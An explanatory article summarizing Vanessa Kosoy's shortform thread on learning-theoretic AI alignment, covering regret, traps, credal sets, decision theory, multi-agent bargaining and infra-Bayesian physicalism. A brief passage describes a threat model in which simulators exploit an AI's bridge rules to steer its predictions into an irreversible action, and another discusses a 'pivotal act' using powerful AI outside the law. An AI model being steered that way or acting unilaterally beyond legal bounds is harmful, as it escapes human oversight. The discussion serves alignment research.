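# Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform: open problems in learning-theoretic AI alignment

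## What the thread is and the theory it assumes

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* is a comment thread that Kosoy began on 18 October 2019. It appears on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to). A "shortform" on these sites is a thread where one author posts ideas too brief or unfinished for an article, and readers reply underneath. Kosoy's has grown to about 405,000 characters, the length of a book, and much of it is mathematics, including definitions, conjectures and proof sketches.

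Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The thread is part of what Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme that aims to base alignment on theorems about what agents can learn. Kosoy contrasts this with the formal logic popular at MIRI, in which researchers typically postulate a model of the agent, often one that no computer could run. Learning theorists instead start by specifying what a good agent should achieve, then ask how much data and computing time that takes. In an exchange about launching a superintelligent AI, Kosoy said the evidence of alignment that would count is a detailed mathematical theory, with experiments and other sciences confirming its assumptions.

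Kosoy set out the agenda in a 2018 document and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*. There is also a reading list. In the winter of 2024, Kosoy recorded a lecture series on the agenda for scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme. The thread is rougher than these sources but relies on them, and some entries cite problems from the 2023 document only by number.

The thread's only organization comes from six "master posts", comments that each gather the entries on one topic. The first topic is alignment protocols, which are draft designs for an AI that would serve its user. The second is infra-Bayesianism, the theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which an agent holds sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. The third is the physicalist extension of that theory, now called Formal Computational Realism, in which hypotheses concern both the physical world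 and the results of computations. The fourth is metacognitive agents, which form beliefs about programs they could run. The fifth is selection and coherence theorems, which are attempts to prove that any system meeting some condition, such as having a great deal of influence on the world, must behave like an agent with goals. The sixth is multi-agency, or what happens when several such agents interact.

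Some readers' replies ask for a definition, some dispute the philosophy, and a few find real errors. When a commenter called harfe showed that a claim about influential systems failed for certain geometric shapes, Kosoy weakened the claim and admitted to having "really been sloppy with this shortform". Many entries have such edits in the middle of the text. Names also change over the thread. The "quasi-Bayesianism" of the early entries is the precursor of infra-Bayesianism.

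The thread mixes mathematics with entries on strategy and ethics. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a "pivotal act", in which one group builds a very powerful AI and uses it, outside existing law, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Kosoy agrees with critics that this looks hostile, and drafts a list of commitments for a group that can align an AI but cannot assemble an international project. The first and firmest is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the group or not opposing it. In moral philosophy, Kosoy holds that human preferences are partial to the people close to us, that utilitarianism is "very confused", and that the same confusion helped cause the failure of MIRI's earlier theoretical programme by focusing it on paradoxes of unbounded utility. Much of the thread combines several fields, and Kosoy complains that journals lack reviewers for such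 work. For example, an author who uses learning theory to solve a problem in metaphysics, and then uses the metaphysics to interpret quantum mechanics, will find no reviewers who can follow both steps.

### Hypotheses, regret and traps

The mathematics starts from an agent that takes an action and receives an observation at each step. Some observations come with reward. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation based on everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it can consider, and its prior is the weight it gives each one before it has seen anything. A Bayesian agent updates these weights by Bayes's rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

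Regret measures what ignorance costs such an agent. Write V(h, γ) for the best expected utility that an agent could get if somebody told it that hypothesis h was true. The number γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the agent cares about later rewards; close to 1 it is very patient. Write V(ζ, γ) for the best it can get when it knows only the prior ζ. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\left[V(h,\gamma)\right] - V(\zeta,\gamma).$$

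A prior is learnable if this difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A patient agent then loses almost nothing by starting out ignorant, because the time it spends learning is short compared with the time it cares about. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this loss.

A simple example shows when this works. An agent faces two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 0, and it considers each equally likely to be the good one. If it can switch freely, it can learn which is better by pressing one. With total utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its regret is (1 − γ)/2, which approaches 0 as the agent becomes more patient (γ → 1). If the first press instead locks in the choice forever, an agent that knew the good button would still get 1, but this agent can expect only ½, so its regret is ½ for every γ.

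The locked button is a trap, an irreversible mistake after which the agent can never do well again. Kosoy often returns to traps because they are central to AI risk and because nobody can explain long-term planning without them. Attacks on the user, corruption of the AI's reward signal and harmful self-modification are all traps. A common principle in reinforcement learning is to be optimistic about untried actions, since the agent learns something even when the result is bad, but this is disastrous when some of those actions are traps.

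Traps cause two problems, one statistical and one computational. The statistical problem, shown in the example, is that in general no algorithm can guarantee low regret. One might then settle for the policy that is best on average under the prior, but computing that policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. In an entry on metacognitive agents, "subproblem 1.2" is the computational side of the trap problem and "subproblem 2.1" is the statistical side, following the agenda's numbering.

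### A world larger than the agent

Most guarantees of this sort assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. This assumption is almost impossible to satisfy for an agent in the real world. The agent must compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler to run than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, other people, other computers and perhaps a machine that predicts what the agent will do. Kosoy calls every Bayesian agent "dogmatic" because it can only consider computationally simple hypotheses, and so assumes that its environment is computationally simple.

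Learning theorists call the alternative the agnostic setting, where they assume nothing about the truth and seek only the best available approximation. The theory of this setting is well developed for predicting labels in a fixed dataset, but Kosoy knew of no agnostic result for reinforcement learning when writing the entry on the subject, and proposed a setting between the two.

The entry illustrates the proposal with a slot machine that has a continuum of arms, one for each number between 0 and 1. In the realizable case, the reward is a polynomial function of the arm with degree at most d, so d + 1 pulls determine the whole function and therefore the best arm. If the reward can be any function, pulling one arm gives no information about its neighbours, and no number of pulls is sure to find the best. In the intermediate case, each hypothesis is only that the reward is never below a certain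 polynomial, which can be true even when the reward function is too irregular for the agent to describe. The agent aims for a reward at least as high as the best that any true lower bound guarantees. It picks the bound with the highest peak among those that still fit the data, pulls the arm at that peak, and drops the bound if the reward falls short. Kosoy expected this to converge quickly for small d but had not derived the rate.

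### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A hypothesis such as "the reward is at least this much" rules out some probability distributions and leaves the rest open. The remaining distributions form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For a yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.7. The agent has no view about which values in the interval are more likely, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

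An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected utility to maximize. Infra-Bayesianism tells it to judge each action by the worst distribution in the set and to take the action whose worst case is best. For a credal set Θ and a utility function U,

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[U(a)].$$

This is the maximin rule. Used with a single wide set, it could paralyze the agent, because almost anything could go wrong. The agent therefore has many hypotheses, some vague and some sharp. Kosoy thinks of each as a property that the environment may or may not have. The aim is to guarantee that whenever the environment has one of these properties, the agent's utility converges to at least the maximin value for that property. The agent would then benefit from any pattern in the world that it can express, even if it understands little of the rest.

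### The bet that Alice should refuse

The thread's best-known argument for all this uses a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look acceptable to the gambler but together are certain to lose money. Bayesians have long used Dutch books to show that beliefs ought to obey the laws of probability, but Kosoy used one against Bayesians. Alice, a Bayesian, accepts any bet if she can choose her side, because at least one side has a non-negative expected value. Omega, the usual name in this literature for a being that predicts other agents' choices, offers her only the bets on which she will pick the wrong side, so she loses for as long as Omega keeps playing.

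One commenter objected that Omega knows how the bets will turn out, whereas the bookie in a classical Dutch book knows nothing that the gambler doesn't. The commenter argued that losing to a bookie who knows which horse will win is no sign of irrationality, and that the natural remedy was for Alice to treat the offer itself as evidence and revise her probabilities.

Kosoy replied that revision would not help Alice, and gave a sharper version. Alice can take a bet that pays 2 if X is true and costs 1 if it is false, take the reverse bet, or refuse both. Her probability for X, after any updating she chooses to do, is p.

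| Choice | Expected value at probability p | Worst case over all p |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 3p − 1 | −1, at p = 0 |
| Bet against X | 2 − 3p | −1, at p = 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The two expected values add up to 1, so one of them is always at least ½, and no value of p makes refusal the best choice. But if Omega makes X false whenever Alice bets on it and true whenever she bets against it, she loses 1 every time. An agent whose credal set contains every p from 0 to 1 has a worst case of −1 for both bets, so it refuses. It also refuses with any narrower interval that extends below ⅓ and above ⅔. If Alice has a coin that Omega cannot predict, she should play, because choosing her side by the coin earns ½ per round on average whatever Omega does.

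Kosoy conceded in the reply that the example is a Dutch book only against Bayesian belief combined with causal decision theory, not against Bayesianism as such. A causal reasoner considers only what her action would cause, and Alice's bet has no physical effect on X, so she uses the same p for both bets. An evidential reasoner instead uses the probability of X given that she bets on it. That probability is close to zero, so she refuses to bet while keeping a single probability distribution.

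So the example does not force anyone to give up ordinary probabilities. Kosoy still thinks it is useful, partly because it shows the infra-Bayesian solution in its simplest form. Her other reason is that people often justify subjective probability by the bets a rational person would accept. That justification assumes a theory of decision, so anyone who has become unsure about decision theory has reason to reexamine probability too. The stronger argument for credal sets is probably the one about worlds too large to describe, which does not depend on Omega.

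Another natural objection is that the maximin rule is arbitrarily pessimistic, and that an agent could instead give the worst case a weight t and the best case a weight 1 − t. A commenter pointed out that economists call this the Hurwicz criterion. Kosoy shows that such an agent behaves like a maximin agent with a smaller credal set, obtained by mixing every distribution in the original set, in the proportion t to 1 − t, with the distribution most favourable to the chosen action. For example, if t = ½ and every p is allowed, each of Alice's bets scores ½ · (−1) + ½ · 2 = ½, so she takes one, say the bet on X. The distribution most favourable to that bet is p = 1, and mixing shrinks her interval from [0, 1] to [½, 1]. Over the smaller interval, the worst case is ½ for the bet on X and −1 for the reverse bet, so plain maximin also picks the bet on X. However, the smaller set depends on the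 agent's utility function, and Kosoy concedes that if this function is complicated, the resulting prior will be rather biased.

### Who will prove the theorems

The research programme needs many proofs, and the thread has a backlog of them. One long entry begins with a warning that Kosoy believes all or most of its claims but has not written out every proof in detail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which finds formal proofs, succeeded on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This moved Kosoy towards the view that building AI proof assistants is a good way to reduce AI risk. They would speed up work on the theory of agents, and would help more as AI became more capable and dangerous.

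Kosoy later narrowed the claim in an edit, endorsing such work only at a hypothetical safety-conscious project that kept its methods secret, and not at DeepMind. Commenters doubted that the methods would stay limited to proofs, because they may also make general models better at reasoning. Kosoy replied that other fields lack the endless supply of checkable examples that formal proof provides, but granted that some techniques might transfer.

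Proof is only part of the work. Kosoy says that much of the theory of agents consists of searching for the right formalizations, and in a footnote to the entry she expects proof assistants to help only until proof search stops being the bottleneck. Even if a machine could settle any well-posed conjecture, someone would still have to define what a trap, a user or an agent is.

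## Open problems about learning and decision-making

Two toy problems in the thread show how much an agent's speed at learning a credal set depends on how its hypotheses describe that set. Both are bandit (slot-machine) problems in which an imaginary opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, picks the worst outcome that the true hypothesis permits. The agent makes a mistake whenever it earns less than it could have guaranteed against Murphy if it had known that hypothesis.

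In the first problem, each hypothesis is an equation that is linear in its own coefficients. Suppose that arm a returns two numbers between 0 and 1, a reward x and a second reading y, and that the hypothesis (h₁, h₂, h₃) is that h₁x + h₂y = h₃a. This only restricts the outcome to a line. As with the polynomial slot machine in the previous section, the agent acts on the surviving equation that guarantees the highest reward. If the reward is at least the guaranteed amount, the agent has made no mistake, because the true equation also survives and guaranteed no more. If the reward falls short, the outcome must violate the equation, which is therefore false. The outcome also gives a linear condition that the true coefficients satisfy and the rejected ones don't, so the surviving hypotheses span a smaller space. Each mistake removes at least one dimension, so the agent makes at most dim X mistakes,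 where X is the space of coefficients, which has three dimensions in this example.

The second problem replaces equations with inequalities. Arms and hypotheses are both points on a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and under hypothesis h, arm a gives a reward of at least h · a. If h is true, the arm a = h guarantees a reward of 1. But Murphy can give a reward of 1 − ε at every arm outside a small cap around that point. Each of these rewards rules out only the hypotheses within a distance of about √(2ε) of the arm pulled, and the number of caps of that size that fit on the sphere grows like ε^(−d/2). The agent may need that many rounds before its average loss drops below ε. For ε = 0.01, this factor is 100 on an ordinary sphere (d = 2) and ten billion when d = 10. The result is also a reason to be less hopeful about the polynomial slot machine, whose hypotheses are lower bounds too.

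Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covers the easy case, where every arm has an unknown credal set and linear equations describe the sets. The paper proves an upper bound on the regret of an algorithm called IUCB, and a separate bound for problems with a positive gap, roughly a margin between the best arms and the rest. It also proves lower bounds in special cases, so part of the dependence on the problem's parameters is unavoidable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows arbitrary convex sets and lets nature choose from them in response to the agent's past play. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, but they determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that shrinks as a power of the number of rounds. One kind of hypothesis in the paper has a single recommended action in each state and places no constraint on the other actions.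 The only constraint on the recommended action is that the expected reward, plus a score for the next state, is at least some constant.

The same idea works for pure prediction. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual label and no label ruled out by the true hypothesis, which may itself permit several labels. Over N rounds, the best achievable number of mistakes for any hypothesis class is either constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. In experimental work, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements worst-case planning for finite problems, using distributions that each have an added constant.

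### Could another rule replace the worst case?

All these results assume the maximin rule. Kosoy tried to justify it using learnability, which is not among the classical axioms for rational choice. Let D be any continuous function that scores credal sets over short stretches of experience, and suppose the agent chooses the policy whose stretches score highest. D is learnable for a class of hypotheses if a patient agent's regret, measured by this score, shrinks to zero under every hypothesis in the class.

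The mixtures of optimism and pessimism from the previous section pass this test for finite environments without traps. Monotonically increasing rules, which never give a larger set a lower score, also seem to pass, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because an agent that uses one can assume that nature acts in its favor. A rule that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another is not learnable in general. It is an open problem whether any learnable rule exists besides the mixtures and the monotonically increasing rules. Such a rule would mean that infra-Bayesianism has an unexplored generalization. If there is none, maximin gains a new kind of justification, because the mixtures mostly reduce to it.

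Kosoy's second argument is that maximin can express almost any guarantee one might want. Suppose we want an agent whose long-run utility in every environment μ is at least f(μ), for a function f of our choice. We can write that demand as a hypothesis for a maximin agent to learn. Doing at least as well as a fixed policy and keeping regret small are both demands of this form. This makes maximin a convenient language for stating goals, but one so general that it rules out very little. Kosoy grants this and says the real content has to come from theorems about which hypothesis classes agents can learn.

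### Decisions that someone has predicted

In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers an agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An agent following causal decision theory takes both, since its choice can't change what is already inside. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including inside Omega's prediction, so it takes only the second box. But applying FDT requires knowing what would be true if a fixed procedure gave a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory general definition of that.

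Kosoy's early solution lets Murphy guess what the agent will do, and gives the agent an enormous reward, called Nirvana, if its action proves the guess wrong. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for 0.1, and on heads it pays the agent 1, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that refuses gets 0, because Murphy guesses that it will refuse. If Murphy made that guess about an agent that pays, the agent would reach Nirvana on tails, so Murphy has to guess correctly. The paying agent then averages ½ · 1 − ½ · 0.1 = 0.45 per round, which is more than 0, so a maximin agent pays.

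A commenter objected that this changes the rewards and so formalizes the wrong problem. Kosoy replied that when the problem is repeated, an agent with these beliefs learns to get the reward an FDT agent would get, so an outside observer would have to call the agent rational regardless of what it believes about Nirvana.

A 2025 entry turns this trick into a general rule, Disambiguative Decision Theory (DDT). The agent has a set Θ of distributions over what might happen, including its own behaviour. To evaluate a policy π, it counts losses only in outcomes where its behaviour is consistent with π, and takes the worst case:

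$$\pi^*=\arg\min_\pi\ \max_{\mu\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathbf{1}_\pi L].$$

Here L is the loss, and 𝟏_π is 1 when the behaviour is consistent with π and 0 otherwise. Inconsistent outcomes therefore count as zero loss, which is another form of Nirvana. The table shows the rule applied to Newcomb's problem and to a transparent version, in which the agent can see into both boxes. In the transparent version, Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box after seeing the large one full. An agent that sees the large box empty always takes both. Losses are in thousands of dollars below the maximum of $1,001,000.

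| Policy | Loss if Omega predicted one-boxing | Loss if Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | 1 | 0 (inconsistent) | 1 |
| Newcomb: take both | 0 (inconsistent) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transparent: take one if full | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transparent: take both if full | 0 (inconsistent) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

DDT takes one box in Newcomb's original problem but is indifferent in the transparent version. If Omega predicts two-boxing there, the agent sees an empty box and takes both. A committed one-boxer would do the same on seeing an empty box, so the agent never falsifies the prediction.

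Kosoy defines two conditions that separate such cases from the rest. A problem is pseudocausal if what happens never depends on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. The transparent Newcomb problem is not pseudocausal, because Omega leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full, and the agent then never sees it full. Stability is a weaker condition, which every pseudocausal problem meets. A problem is stable if it has an FDT-optimal policy that the behaviour of an agent following a worse policy could never perfectly match. The main theorem is that, for any stable problem, DDT and FDT recommend the same policy once the problem is repeated enough times.

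Repeating the problem can expose wrong predictions. Suppose that when Omega expects two-boxing, it sometimes fills the large box by accident, with probability ε. The transparent problem is then pseudocausal. A one-boxer's behaviour stays consistent with k predictions of two-boxing only if the box is empty all k times, which has probability (1 − ε)^k, so over many rounds the tie breaks in favour of one-boxing. The closer a problem is to being unstable, the more rounds this takes. Kosoy argues that real agents are never certain which problem they face, and that an agent that sees something supposedly impossible should conclude that it is in a different problem. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help an agent that faces a nearly unstable problem only once.

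All four theories agree when outcomes depend on the policy only through the actions the agent actually takes and the causal interpretation of the problem matches this. They don't all agree when the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against itself. In this game, Omega tosses a coin, and the other player's move is Omega's prediction of what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. Agents following causal or evidential decision theory defect, while an agent following DDT cooperates if the game has enough rounds.

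Oddly, adding the same constant to every loss can change what DDT recommends, because inconsistent outcomes still count as zero. As the constant grows without limit, DDT approaches an "idealized" version that makes an FDT-optimal choice in stable problems without any repetition. But Kosoy suspects that no agent can learn to follow this version, because its recommendations jump when probabilities change only slightly.

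It is also awkward to judge DDT against a theory that Kosoy considers ill-defined. A follow-up therefore proposes a different test, which an agent fails if it would ever gain by binding itself in advance. A causal agent fails in Newcomb's problem because it would do best to commit to taking one box before Omega makes its prediction.

### Rich hypotheses that a computer can handle

The bounds so far are on the number of rounds or mistakes, not on computing time, and Appel and Kosoy explicitly leave computational efficiency aside. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists hypothesis classes for which fast algorithms exist. The standard example is Markov decision processes (MDPs) with few states, environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. These classes exclude traps, usually do not favour simple explanations, and are too limited to describe the real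 world.

The Solomonoff prior is a much richer choice. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Exact inference is NP-hard even if the prior is limited to fast programs. One reason is that pseudorandom generators expand a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips, and exact inference would require distinguishing them.

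Kosoy came to think this may be less damaging than it looks. The agenda describes an environment that gives reward only after the agent types a password of n bits. The environment has a short description, but finding the password takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so no regret bound can depend only mildly on description length. Extracting a seed is the same kind of task. Kosoy therefore conjectures that learning with a time-limited Solomonoff prior is feasible if the regret bound allows a penalty exponential in the length of the seed. The supporting evidence is a theorem that a related measure of complexity would be easy to compute on average if pseudorandom generators did not exist. Kosoy admits that this evidence is much weaker because the result holds only on average.

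Another approach, from Kosoy's entry on planning, builds large environments by combining small MDPs without traps in two ways. The first way puts independent processes side by side. Twenty processes with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but a planner can treat them separately. The second way nests a fast process inside a slow one. An action in the slow process is the long-run frequency with which the agent visits states and takes actions in the fast one, so a traveller can choose a destination without planning each keystroke of the booking. Given some restrictions on the reward, the agent can find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description, even when the number of states is exponential. Nobody has worked out how much data an agent would need to learn which of these environments it is in.

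Hypotheses could also be sentences of a logic. In infra-Bayesian logic, each proposition stands for a credal set, "and" is the intersection of two sets, and "or" is the smallest convex set that contains both. The logic has no "not". Kosoy first proposed a version with quantifiers and predicates, then noted that its "and" and "for all" are discontinuous except on finite sets, so the definitions need repair. The simplest version has only propositions joined by "and" and "or". For classical logic, it is NP-hard to decide whether a list of such statements is consistent. Kosoy conjectures that a polynomial-time method exists when all the sets are affine, meaning that linear equations, rather than inequalities, define them within the space of distributions.

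As evidence, Kosoy considers a similar logic in which propositions stand for subspaces of a vector space. The candidate method gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for its share of the total dimension, and uses linear programming to check whether compatible numbers exist. Kosoy conjectures that the statements are consistent exactly when such numbers exist.

This second conjecture is false over the real numbers. A counterexample is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. It exists in a three-dimensional space with arithmetic modulo 2, so the dimensions ⅓ for points and ⅔ for lines pass the test. In a real vector space, the same statements about points and lines imply that 2x = 0 for some vector x, which forces the whole space to be zero. Dimensions alone do not distinguish these two cases. The conjecture about affine credal sets may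 still be true, but it loses its main support.

### Agents that study their own computations

When an environment has traps, an agent may fail to learn even with a rich and tractable hypothesis class, because it may be unable to test its hypotheses safely. One entry proposes a procedure in which each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent explores at random among the actions that all its remaining hypotheses call safe. Each time it rules out hypotheses, more actions may qualify, and it explores again. The principle is to be optimistic about uncertainty the agent can easily resolve and pessimistic about the rest. Deciding whether an agent can learn despite traps is NP-hard in general, but Kosoy argues that an algorithm can efficiently check whether this procedure will succeed.

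Metacognitive agents go further by experimenting on programs instead of the world. They run these programs on an external computer called the envelope. Suppose such an agent's prior covers several environments, some with traps. The agent can compute what the prior predicts after any given history, but finding the best plan is intractable. It therefore uses the prediction program as a simulator, feeding in imaginary histories and looking for a coarser pattern in the results, such as a small machine that marks which actions are safe. It then plans with that pattern. A bad move in the simulator does no harm, so the agent can explore there freely.

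Kosoy intends this to address both sides of the trap problem. Planning with the coarse pattern replaces the intractable search for the best policy. Because the agent keeps running the simulator from its current situation, it can also exploit any useful pattern that new observations make available. But the guarantee holds only if such a pattern exists, so the agent gains nothing if no simple pattern separates the safe actions from the traps.

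Regret is harder to define for these agents. No real agent could match one that already knows the result of every computation, so that comparison is too strict. Ignoring the agents' beliefs about computations and judging only their behaviour in the outside world is too weak a standard, because they then get no credit for using the envelope to secure a better guarantee. Kosoy wants regret bounds between these two standards.

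### Several agents

An infra-Bayesian agent that plays a repeated game against other agents can learn to secure its maximin payoff, but it can do this knowing only the rules and nothing about the other players. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome that gives each player more than their maximin payoff can be an equilibrium if the players are patient. So we can't predict much about the outcome just from knowing that the agents learn.

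Kosoy gets a more precise prediction by matching players at random from a large population, in which some die each round and newcomers replace them. A steady state always exists, in which patient learners play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Unfortunately, in the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual defection, since players never meet the same opponent again. Kosoy expects cooperation to return if players can see a limited part of each other's history, but has not proved it.

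One proposal in the thread is to use bargaining for an AI that serves several people. Nash's classical solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a disagreement point, which is what each person gets if talks fail. The hard part is choosing this point. If it is each person's maximin payoff, Alice's gains are measured from what she would get if everyone else tried to make her as badly off as possible. Kosoy instead builds the point recursively, by finding the best outcome for each group that leaves one person out and then assigning each person the lowest payoff they receive in any of those outcomes.

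Suppose one person wants only to exist and a second wants the first not to exist. The first person's disagreement payoff is 0 and the second's is −1. If the first person exists with probability p, the product of gains is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. With n people who want to exist and one who wants them all gone, each of the n exists with probability n/(n + 1), so a single hostile person has little influence in a large group.

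A commenter worried about a procedure that considers making people disappear. Kosoy replied that this happens only if enough people want it strongly enough. She also proposed a version in which everyone exists and the smaller groups only determine whose preferences count. In that version, some people can have a disagreement point they consider worse than death because of others' hostile preferences.

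## Which computations the universe runs, and which of them are agents

The agents discussed so far all stand outside their environment. They receive observations and send back actions, but nothing in the environment can create, copy, modify or destroy them. AI theorists call this the Cartesian picture. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and MIRI calls the problem of how such an agent should form beliefs "naturalized induction".

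In an early entry, Kosoy asks how an agent can plan for events after its own death, as Alice does when she leaves her fortune to her children. Being reprogrammed with new goals also counts as death. Such an agent needs goals about the world itself, since it observes nothing after its death. It must also learn from other agents' deaths that its own will not be special. For example, a robot on a grid that began at cell 0 and time 0 can't be confident about this, because its death has a very short description, and a law of nature that makes an exception for it is barely more complex than one that doesn't. A robot that began at cell 2,439,495 and time 9,653,302 doesn't have this problem, because its death takes longer to describe.

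Ordinary Cartesian agents give themselves the same special status. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel point out that the laws of physics alone are not enough to predict what a camera will record. A Cartesian hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that translate, for example, quantum fields into pixel values, and these rules are probably longer than the laws themselves. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. This event has a short description in the agent's terms, so adding a rule that a constant of nature changes whenever it happens makes the hypothesis only a few bits longer. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

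Long bridge rules may also be dangerous. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan how a civilization in a simpler universe could exploit them. It would simulate the AI and write the simulated observations somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits of bridge rules, a simplicity prior makes the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the real world. The simulators would then control what the AI expects, and one false prediction could make it do something irreversible.

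### A joint belief about programs and physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe the world from no particular viewpoint, and the agent searches that world for its own program. Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of possible physical histories of the universe, which it may describe in any terms. All hypotheses share a second set, Γ, whose elements are the possible ways to assign an output to every program. A hypothesis is essentially a credal set over pairs from Γ and Φ, so it can link the two, for instance by requiring that a certain screen show a certain program's output.

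Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this precise. It adds a set α of computational universes to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical history x. The universes in α are those that agree with every fact about computations that the physics determines. The program P runs if it has the same output in every universe in α. The transform allows a set α only if replacing y with other members of α, while keeping x fixed, never gives a result the hypothesis forbids.

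A toy case with a single program P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a single screen shows how this works.

| Hypothesis | Does P run? |
|---|---|
| P's output is unknown, and the screen shows it | Yes |
| P's output is unknown, and the screen shows 0 regardless | Possibly |
| P certainly outputs 0, and the screen shows 0 regardless | Yes |

When the screen shows P's output, α can't contain both outputs. If it did, we could change the output from 0 to 1 and leave the screen at 0, which the hypothesis rules out. When P's output is unknown and the screen doesn't depend on it, the hypothesis allows this change, so α may contain both. But it doesn't have to, because a more detailed description of the same world might include something that depends on P.

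The last row shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. Changing P's output contradicts the hypothesis even though nothing physical depends on it, so P counts as running. P also counts as running if the agent gives each output a probability of ½, since changing every 1 to a 0 would raise the probability of 0 to 1. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program therefore counts as running.

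The agent finds itself by checking whether the universe runs its source code, and on which inputs. For example, to test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it compares the case where its program raises the left hand on seeing a red room with the case where it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the agent is seeing a red room somewhere in that world. When it plans, the agent treats its program's output as its own choice only for inputs that it reaches through a continuous chain of real memories. Otherwise it would have to account for simulations of itself with fake memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

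The agent's goals must also be about computations. Hypotheses can describe physics in different terms, so a goal stated in physical terms would need bridge rules of its own. As Kosoy told Filan, a physicalist paperclip maximizer would want the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips. It would value simulated paperclips as highly as metal ones.

### Why more computation is always better

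In the toy case, the agent can be certain that P runs but never that it doesn't. Under the maximin rule, an agent that dislikes P must assume that P is running no matter what the agent does, so the dislike cannot guide its choices. The original theory therefore imposes the monotonicity principle, under which the universe running more programs can never increase an agent's loss.

For example, an agent might care only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It must consider having both at least as good as having only one, and having only one at least as good as having neither, so it can't prefer never to see the red room. By the same reasoning, no outcome is worse than the destruction of the universe, and creating a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. Most people would disagree, and would rather that nobody ran a program that amounts to a person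 in agony. Kosoy has called this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and admitted that every known way to resolve it required accepting something philosophically strange.

A later entry removes the principle by relaxing a condition on hypotheses about which programs run. In effect, the original theory accepted only hypotheses that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. The new condition requires the transform to allow everything the hypothesis allows, but it may allow more. Kosoy interprets this as two requirements. If the output of P determines whether Q runs, then P must run too, and if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither.

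Kosoy defines a "conservative" bridge transform to build such hypotheses from theories of physics. Under this transform, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For example, P does not run when what the screen shows does not depend on P. An agent can then prefer a world without P, because the worst case no longer always includes P.

Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that the universe runs a given program, but it can't confidently learn that the universe isn't running it, and this restricts the guarantees that anyone could prove. So an agent might now want to prevent suffering, but presumably no one could prove that it will find out whether any remains.

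Another entry proposes a "transcartesian" agent, a physicalist AI that treats its user as special. Kosoy wonders whether humans are Cartesian agents, given how odd monotonicity seems to us and how long people resisted the idea that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Each of the transcartesian agent's hypotheses includes a rule for extracting the user's actions and observations from the physical history, and those actions must match what the user's own program would do. The agent's goals can then depend on the user's experiences and need not be monotonic.

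This brings back bridge rules, though only for the user, and with them the risk that the AI will come to believe it is in a simulation. Kosoy answers that the user would find the same hypothesis compelling, so the AI's beliefs would still match the user's. That is reassuring only if people reason like Cartesian agents. Otherwise, a user who would reject the simulation hypothesis on reflection could still end up with an AI that believes it.

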